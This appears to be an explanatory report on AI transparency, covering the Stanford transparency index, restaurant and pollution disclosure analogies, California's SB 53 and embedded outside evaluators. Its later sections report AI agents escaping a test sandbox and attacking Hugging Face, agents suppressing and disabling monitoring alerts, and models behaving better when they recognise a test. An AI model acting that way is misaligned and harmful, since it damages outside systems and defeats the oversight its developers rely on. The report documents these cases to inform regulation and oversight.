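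Companies earn points for disclosing their practices, whether or not those practices are good. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, shows Meta's answers beside the scoring guide. On the people who write training data, the guide's sample of an answer that would earn the point describes an invented company that pays American staff $20 an hour and Kenyan contractors 15,000 shillings a month.

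Two researchers score every answer separately. In 2025 Wan and colleagues scored 1,300 answers this way, agreed on 89% of them at first and settled the rest by discussion. They then sent each company its draft scores and gave it a week to reply. On average, companies corrected or added to about 19 answers, and their scores rose by almost 10 points.

In 2023 the researchers wrote the first draft of the answers from web searches, and in 2024 they asked companies to supply it in reports. Only seven companies wrote reports in 2025, so the researchers wrote six more themselves with help from an AI agent. For each company, the agent found relevant material that the humans had missed on about 13 indicators, and missed material that the humans had found on about 8.

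### Meta's answers about Llama 4

The table shows five of the 100 indicators. Llama 4 was Meta's main model in 2025. Tokens are the pieces of text or images that a model processes.

| Indicator | What Meta disclosed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | About 40 trillion tokens for one version, 22 trillion for the other | 1 |
| Computing power used in the final training run | 7.38 million hours on a named type of chip | 0 |
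| Energy used in the final training run | The hours, and a power draw of 700 watts per chip | 0 |
| Open weights | A page where people can download the model | 1 |
| Code to train and run the model | A link to code that does not include the training code | 0 |

The guide requires computing power to be reported as a number of calculations, so hours on a chip don't count. A reader can estimate the energy used by multiplying 7.38 million hours by 700 watts, or about 5,200 megawatt-hours, but Meta got no point because it had not worked out the figure itself. The researchers were more lenient about the size of the data, accepting a combined total for each version although the guide requires separate figures for text and images. Single points are therefore rough judgements, and a gap of two or three points between companies means little.

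### Three editions

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Lowest | Companies that wrote their own reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 | None |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The group behind the StarCoder model, 85 | Adept, 33 | 14 of 19 contacted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | 7 of 23 contacted |

Between the last two editions, Meta fell from 60 points to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) identifies four subjects on which the whole industry discloses little. Companies earned 15% of the available points on training data properties (such as size and languages), 25% on usage, 26% on computing power and 29% on their models' impact.

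Some companies explained why they withheld information. Google argued that exact figures for computing power could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence, which said the information was proprietary.

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December, but two other scorecards came out that year. *Silent Updates* (2026) covers what companies disclose after releasing a model. The nine companies it scored averaged 44% of the available points, with OpenAI first and Meta last. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, includes 21 questions based on the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. Two small models from Meta's older Llama 3.2 series earned 31 points out of 42, tying for third place. Wan and colleagues had given Meta 31 out of 100. A company's standing evidently depends a good deal on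 the questions and on which of its models are scored.

### How much of the rise and fall was real

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, so the average score did not rise from 37 to 58 because the indicators changed. Most of the rise probably came from asking the companies for information. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without that information, the average would have been about 44.

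Three companies submitted the same model in both years, which makes the effect easier to see. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, rose from 25 points to 75 for its Jurassic-2 model. Meta gained 6 points for Llama 2, and OpenAI gained 1 for GPT-4. The public did get new information, but some of it was thin. The largest share concerned data workers, mostly because several companies explained that they didn't use any. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting machine-written text.

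The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers kept only 9 indicators unchanged, altered or combined others to produce 36 more, and wrote 55 new ones. They also raised the standard, so that a company could no longer earn a point by saying, for example, that its model could do "text generation". And they added four companies, all of which finished in the bottom half.

Nine companies appear in both editions. Their average fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of 6 points, compared with 17 across all companies scored. That average hides losses at seven of them, because IBM and Writer rose by 31 and 16 points. Their median fell from 55 to 41. Anthropic and Mistral had stopped writing their own reports by 2025, and companies that didn't write one scored about half as much as those that did. Some of the companies without reports are probably more secretive anyway, but others may have lost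 points for information they would have supplied on a form. Mistral was also scored on different kinds of product, a model that anyone could download in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

Companies can still be compared within one edition, with some allowance for who wrote each report, and the eight companies in both the 2023 and 2024 editions can be compared across those years. The fall in participation doesn't depend on the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to write reports in 2024, and 30% in 2025.

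Individual answers can also be compared directly. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had listed the kinds of behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. Disclosure by the largest companies probably did decline, but by much less than the 17-point drop suggests for the industry as a whole.

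### Open models from secretive companies

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all let anyone download their main models in 2025 but scored only 31, 32 and 26. A download contains the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. People can use them to run, test and modify the model, but not to look up which books it was trained on, what the company paid the people who rated its answers, or how many people use it.

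One indicator covered how much time and computing power Llama 4 needed for a specified task. Meta replied that anyone could measure this because the weights were available, and it received no point.

Having open models is a weak sign that a company will score well. The five companies with open models averaged 50 points and the eight with closed models averaged 35, but IBM accounts for most of that difference. Without IBM, the average for companies with open models falls to 39, and Writer scored 72 with a closed model.

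The kind of customer a company has may matter more. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers, sell to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. Those customers have a reason to ask what is in the model and staff who can understand the answer. Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so customer type can't be the whole explanation.

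### Did anyone act on the scores?

Buyers seem to have had some influence. Bommasani and colleagues write that some companies took part in 2024 because customers had asked how transparent their products were. They do not name the customers or report that any of them switched suppliers.

Wan and colleagues say that the first edition contributed to the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. This is the researchers' own account of their influence, and it concerns their questions more than any company's score. The EU also influenced the index, since the team matched its 2025 questions on training data to an EU template. Bommasani had helped write the EU's code of practice for AI companies.

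Journalists covered the first edition. British lawmakers later pressed Google about its late documentation for Gemini 2.5, but they were concerned with Google's public promises, not its score. There appears to be no recorded case of a regulator acting against a company because it ranked badly.

An earlier audit of face recognition is a better test of whether naming companies works. In 2017 researchers found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some groups than for others. When researchers repeated the audit a year later, those three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as the original ones.

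Bommasani and colleagues made a similar comparison for their index and found that companies new to it in 2024 averaged 57.5 points, only one point below those already scored in 2023. So a bad score in 2023 seems to have mattered less than a direct request for information in 2024. The comparison is weak because companies could decline to take part, and two from the first edition did.

### Disclosure made to raise a score

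Companies published some information only because the index awarded a point for it. AI21 Labs published its first documentation for Jurassic-2 during the 2024 scoring. Writer disclosed that training its model had produced 207 tonnes of carbon emissions. In 2025, 8 of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, some of them for the first time. Of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would take such precautions, 11 had published nothing about them by the end of 2024.

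Information is still useful when a company publishes it to raise its score, but companies tend to go for the easiest points first. Every company in the 2025 edition published its terms of use and a log of changes, which its lawyers and customers want anyway. In 2024, 12 of 14 companies described the risks of their models, but only five published tests for unintended harm and only four published tests for deliberate misuse. Companies also chose which model counted as their main one, so they could pick the one they had documented best.

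Disclosures of this kind may not last. AI21 Labs gave energy and carbon figures in 2024, but the next year it offered a sentence about its suppliers' sustainability programmes instead.

A company could earn many points without changing its model. The tenant whose chatbot gives her the wrong eviction date benefits from a higher score only if someone uses what the company disclosed to press for a fix. Researchers have tried to measure whether people use other published ratings this way, and the best-known example involves restaurants.

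### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had visited kitchens for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door.

Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that restaurants' inspection scores rose by about 5% after hygiene grade cards were introduced. Restaurants with an A took in 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

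Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records, because inspectors might have become more lenient once a low grade could drive away a restaurant's customers. Admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California, which suggested that the kitchens really were cleaner.

Nearly 30 other places, from New York to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that in 61% of the local debates they identified, officials or commentators cited Jin and Leslie's illness result. The new study re-examined that result by extending the hospital records Jin and Leslie had used, which ran from 1995 to 1999, to cover 1983 to 2009.

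The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994, well before grading began, and illness dropped sharply around 1998 in the neighbouring counties too. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to southern counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect".

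Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was clear only when compared with central and northern California, not with the rest of the south, and suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. That is possible, but an outbreak fading across the region would produce the same pattern. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether one county's grades could have cut illness by a fifth across all of Southern California at once.

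The critics' case is stronger, though they didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. Without the illness result, it is hard to rule out that some of the better scores came from lenient inspectors. But the critics didn't prove that grades are useless. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so even improved methods could miss a substantial benefit, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

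The evidence from New York is somewhat encouraging. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that after the city introduced grades, its rate of salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year compared with the rest of the state. Something else in the city could have caused the drop, and the Los Angeles case is a reason not to rely on one such comparison. Daniel Ho, who led the Los Angeles reanalysis, now sits on the transparency index's advisory board.

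### Reductions on paper

Unlike restaurant inspections, the US Toxics Release Inventory relies on figures from the polluters themselves. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much they release, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Supporters of disclosure often credit the publicity, although other environmental rules were also tightening over the same period.

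Some of the reported reductions were not real. Factories are allowed to estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a factory could report a fall by changing its estimation formula, or by reclassifying waste as recycled material, while emitting as much as before. In 2006 the American academics Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings did not always fall when factories reported large reductions.

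The transparency index also depends on what companies choose to disclose. If Meta had given the wrong number of chip hours, the scorers probably would not have noticed. They have no independent check comparable to an air monitor, because the index measures only disclosure. AI21 Labs tripled its score by disclosing more, but its model, Jurassic-2, did not change.

To find out whether scoring companies improves their products, researchers would need to track an independent measure of something that matters to users, such as how often a chatbot gets a legal deadline wrong, at companies with and without a published score. The Los Angeles experience suggests they should also start collecting the data long before the first score comes out.

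## California's SB 53 and disclosure required by law

Companies take part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index voluntarily, although not answering its questions can embarrass them. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has required the largest AI companies to publish how they handle the most severe risks from their models, keep the promises they publish, and report certain serious incidents to the state.

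In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that was stricter than SB 53 and would have required safety tests of some models before release. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". In July 2025 Wiener revised SB 53 based on their advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. According to a California State Assembly analysis, he later made more concessions to win over opponents. He dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which companies the law covers.

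### Which models and which dangers

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. If an AI chip does about 10^15 calculations a second, 10,000 of them running at full speed would need nearly four months to reach that number. At the same speed, the 7.38 million chip hours that Meta disclosed for Llama 4 come to about a quarter of it. The strictest duties apply to companies whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders can look up a company's revenue more easily than its computing power, which most companies do not disclose.

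The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The law does not cover a chatbot that gives thousands of tenants the wrong eviction deadline, even if they lose their homes.

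### One release, step by step

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. SB 53 requires the company to have a safety framework, and OpenAI already had one, the Preparedness Framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it prevents the theft of unreleased models. The company chooses its own approach to each subject, but it must then follow that approach.

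OpenAI also had to publish a report on the model by the time the model was released. Any company with a frontier model must include basic facts in this report, such as the model's intended uses and a way for people to contact the company. A large company must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to involve any.

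A system card, the technical report that companies often issue with a new model, satisfies this duty. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

OpenAI could remove trade secrets from these documents, and any details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published. It would have to describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely could, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore learn that something is missing, but SB 53 gives them no procedure for challenging the removal.

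Other information goes only to officials, mostly at California's Office of Emergency Services, which also prepares the state for earthquakes and fires.

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with a justification |
| Report on a new model | The public | At or before release |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
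| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Summary of reported incidents, without names | The legislature and the governor | Yearly from January 2027 |

SB 53 does not specify what the summaries on internal use must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that companies cover what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards are in place and who makes the decisions. The state's public-records law does not apply to these summaries or to incident reports, so journalists can't use it to obtain them.

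A large company that breaks these rules, or its own framework, risks a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this class, whereas the EU can fine a social media platform up to 6% under its Digital Services Act. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, within days of the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The framework called for special safeguards once a model reached High in cybersecurity, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

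OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for the ability and relied on indirect ones. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

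The complaint has some merit, because OpenAI explained what its promise meant only when it released the model the promise was supposed to restrain. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but the law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding appears to have followed.

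Disclosure needs critical readers, and in this case someone read two technical documents, understood them and noticed a possible conflict within a week. But the Midas Project could only complain, because SB 53 gives private groups no right to sue for penalties.

### What the frameworks promise, and how they change

Companies have published more since lawmakers took an interest. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all issued fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Earlier frameworks had scored poorly. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the best of twelve about a third of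 the available marks.

Companies also revise their frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. Eight of the revisions came with some account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to what the company had committed to do. The accounts did not specifically describe 252 of the 392 changes (64%), and for 118 (30%) they did not mention even the general kind of commitment involved.

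One change was to the threshold at which Google DeepMind would consider a model dangerously good at speeding up AI research. An earlier version gave the example of doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. The next version replaced that figure with a comparison to "historical rates". DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The companies' own accounts of the revisions did not mention 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The employees who write these accounts may describe what they are proudest of.

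SB 53 seems to have made little difference to the share of changes that companies identify. They failed to identify 60% of changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend. The law requires companies to justify a material change but not to list every commitment they altered, so a few general paragraphs may be enough to comply. Zhu suggests requiring companies to list every altered commitment and state whether it became stronger or weaker. A marked-up copy of the old text would also show every change, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest.

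xAI's revision of June 2026 made 44 material changes, by Zhu's count, and came with no account at all. Zhu does not call this a violation, and SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", but the attorney general would have reason to ask xAI for its justification.

These figures depend on many small judgements. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and versions of Claude did much of the coding and all of the independent checks. The versions often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but they agreed fairly well on whether it had mentioned the change at all. Anyone can check the quoted passages against the archived documents.

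### An attack that nobody had to report

The incident-reporting rule faced its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state agreed the attack did not meet the law's threshold.

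Most of the incidents the law counts as critical involve actual harm: someone is hurt because a model's weights were stolen or a company lost control of a model, or a catastrophic risk comes true. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. KQED reads that last exception as covering OpenAI's test. This is debatable, because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not trying to make them deceive it. But the company first judges whether an incident qualifies, and it has little reason to decide that one does.

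The public found out because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and OpenAI chose to explain its part. If the law had applied, OpenAI could have filed a confidential report and told the public nothing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Outsiders don't know whether other companies have had similar escapes.

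In July Wiener told KQED that the law was still strong. By September, Pho reports, he was saying that Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law over the original draft. OpenAI had meanwhile asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, including those that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed the 2024 bill and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. A Business Insider journalist suggested that the company was also advertising how powerful its unreleased models are, which may be true, but the law does have the gap that OpenAI identified.

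### Enforcement, and threats from Washington

No penalty under SB 53 appears to be on public record so far. Attorney General Rob Bonta did act against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He subpoenaed the company for more information at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and in November he sued. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes claims that OpenAI had created a public nuisance and made deceptive promises about safety. Both kinds of claim existed long before SB 53. Bonta wants the court to change how OpenAI works and take any profits from the practices he considers dangerous, which could cost the company far more than $1 million.

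Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures. In October the company had reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. If companies that publish such findings are the most likely to be sued, their rivals may conclude that silence is safer, much as Meta's lawyers became warier of research after the 2021 leak. A broader duty to report would reduce the advantage of silence, because a company that kept a known incident secret would be breaking the law.

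Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws like SB 53. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to do so through the annual defence bill (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). Congress left the proposal out, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state and local rules on the development of AI models for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has formally introduced it. SB 53 remains in force despite these efforts.

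SB 53 cancels any rule on AI companies' management of catastrophic risk that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025. A city council there could not pause an AI company's research over such risks, as the council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did with some of Harvard's recombinant DNA research in 1976.

### New York, Europe and who gets to read

New York and Illinois now have similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compares SB 53 with an earlier version of the New York bill, which had much higher penalties. Hochul then negotiated terms closer to California's. As in California, large companies must publish a safety framework, with redactions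 allowed, but they report serious incidents to the state rather than to the public. New York requires those reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union relies more on officials. Companies can sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that accept its safety chapter send their frameworks and detailed reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only where these would help people assess or reduce severe risks. Zhu adds that they must send each change to a framework within five business days, with an explanation of how and why it changed.

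The AI Office can therefore see passages that companies would remove from a public version in California, and it can ask about them, but outsiders can't tell whether it asks. The Midas Project could not have compared GPT-5.3-Codex with a framework that only the AI Office had.

The American government's early access to new models is even more secretive. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis from October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice, although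 the order says it creates no such requirement. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Officials may have learned a lot from this access, but a tenant, a hospital or a rival company cannot find out what the officials test, what result would delay a release or whether anyone can appeal. There are good reasons to keep a newly discovered weakness secret until engineers have fixed it, but those reasons don't apply to the rules of the process, because an attacker would learn very little from them.

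### Staff who speak up

An employee can alert officials to something a company has left out of its reports, if her contract allows it and she can afford to. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI said it would release former staff from these promises.

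The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted to be able to go public without punishment if those channels failed.

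SB 53 grants part of this. An employee can report a specific, serious danger to the public that arises from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. She can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish her for reporting or use a contract to stop her. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who used it and pass the reports to directors every quarter.

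But these rules cover only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. At OpenAI, that would include a safety tester who thought GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the promised safeguards. It might not include an engineer who built the model's coding tools, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a violation of SB 53. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrower coverage to late amendments. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, so someone who took documents to the press, as Frances Haugen did at Meta, could not rely on it.

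Some former employees have spoken publicly anyway. On 5 October 2026, people who had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind testified before New York City's council, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). They described a reckless culture and a race to build technology that the companies do not know how to control. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, said he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, which could lead to extinction.

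That is a forecast by someone who has seen the work firsthand, and a city council can't check it the way it could check a memo about a skipped test. The hearing also let councillors question the companies in public. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to give a number for the risk of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that a chance of 1%, 10% or 20% would be equally unacceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer had a point about the standard companies should meet, but she did not tell the council how close OpenAI is to meeting it.

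The council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. The incentive would depend on the size of the fines. A fifth of SB 53's maximum penalty, for example, would be $200,000, probably less than a senior engineer at one of these companies earns in a year.

### Disclosure as a first step

Supporters of laws like SB 53 say that governments don't yet know enough to write good detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Required disclosure would give them evidence for better laws later. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. There is also a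 political case for SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law.

The Hugging Face attack partly supports this view, since it showed lawmakers a gap in SB 53 within seven months. But lawmakers learned of the attack from two companies that disclosed it voluntarily, not through any of the law's channels.

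Critics argue that publishing a safety plan doesn't make a company safe. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent". This slightly understates the law, which also requires companies to follow their plans. But companies write the plans themselves, so one that fears a penalty can promise less. Zhu's figures don't show that happening yet. Across all twelve revisions, companies weakened, removed or relocated 78% of the commitments they changed before the law took effect and 72% of those they changed afterwards.

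A disclosure law could also let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem, but that hasn't happened in California so far. Newsweek reports that legislators there introduced bills in December 2026 on independent oversight of the leading AI companies and on models that improve themselves.

Companies have objected to the burden. The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups opposed an earlier version of SB 53 unless Wiener amended it, according to another California State Assembly analysis, and legislators worried about the effect on start-ups. The $500 million threshold largely addresses that worry, and the large companies were already writing most of the documents. Trade secrets are a more serious concern. xAI has sued over AB 2013, California's separate law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's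 *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 avoids much of this conflict by allowing redactions, which leave readers with less information.

Hardly anyone will read a framework or a system card, but a few capable readers are enough if they can get someone to act. The Midas Project, a small non-profit, reads these documents closely and keeps a public log of companies' unannounced edits to their policies. The state could do this work with more authority and with the unredacted text. The Office of Emergency Services must read the incident reports it receives and, from January 2027, publish a yearly summary of them. The definition of "incident" is narrow enough to leave out the attack on Hugging Face, so the first summary may be very short.

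## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

California's officials mostly see documents that AI companies write and send them. Since the autumn of 2026, a few outsiders have been able to examine some companies' work directly. Six employees of METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, work at Anthropic with nearly the same access as its staff. OpenAI has agreed to let four organisations examine parts of its work from the inside.

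Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company's staff may use a dangerous model long before the public can, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models when they attacked Hugging Face in July, so a test of the final version could not have prevented the attack. Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it evaluates models and wanted to work inside the companies, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

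### What each company agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. The terms took longer to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work.

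Anthropic announced the METR team on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its six members have desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

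OpenAI announced its four evaluators a month later and gave each a subject. Apollo is investigating whether models covertly work against the company's controls. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is checking whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar faults. Goodfire is studying what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

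| | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six from Apollo, plus staff from METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Length | Meant to be ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| What they can see | Nearly what an employee can see | Models, records and staff relevant to an agreed subject |
| Payment | None to METR; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | None to Transluce; OpenAI pays for computing |
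| Publication | METR publishes, without a company veto | Evaluators publish, but Transluce may not report on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Company's controls | Can require redactions | Can seek redactions and ask for a delay |

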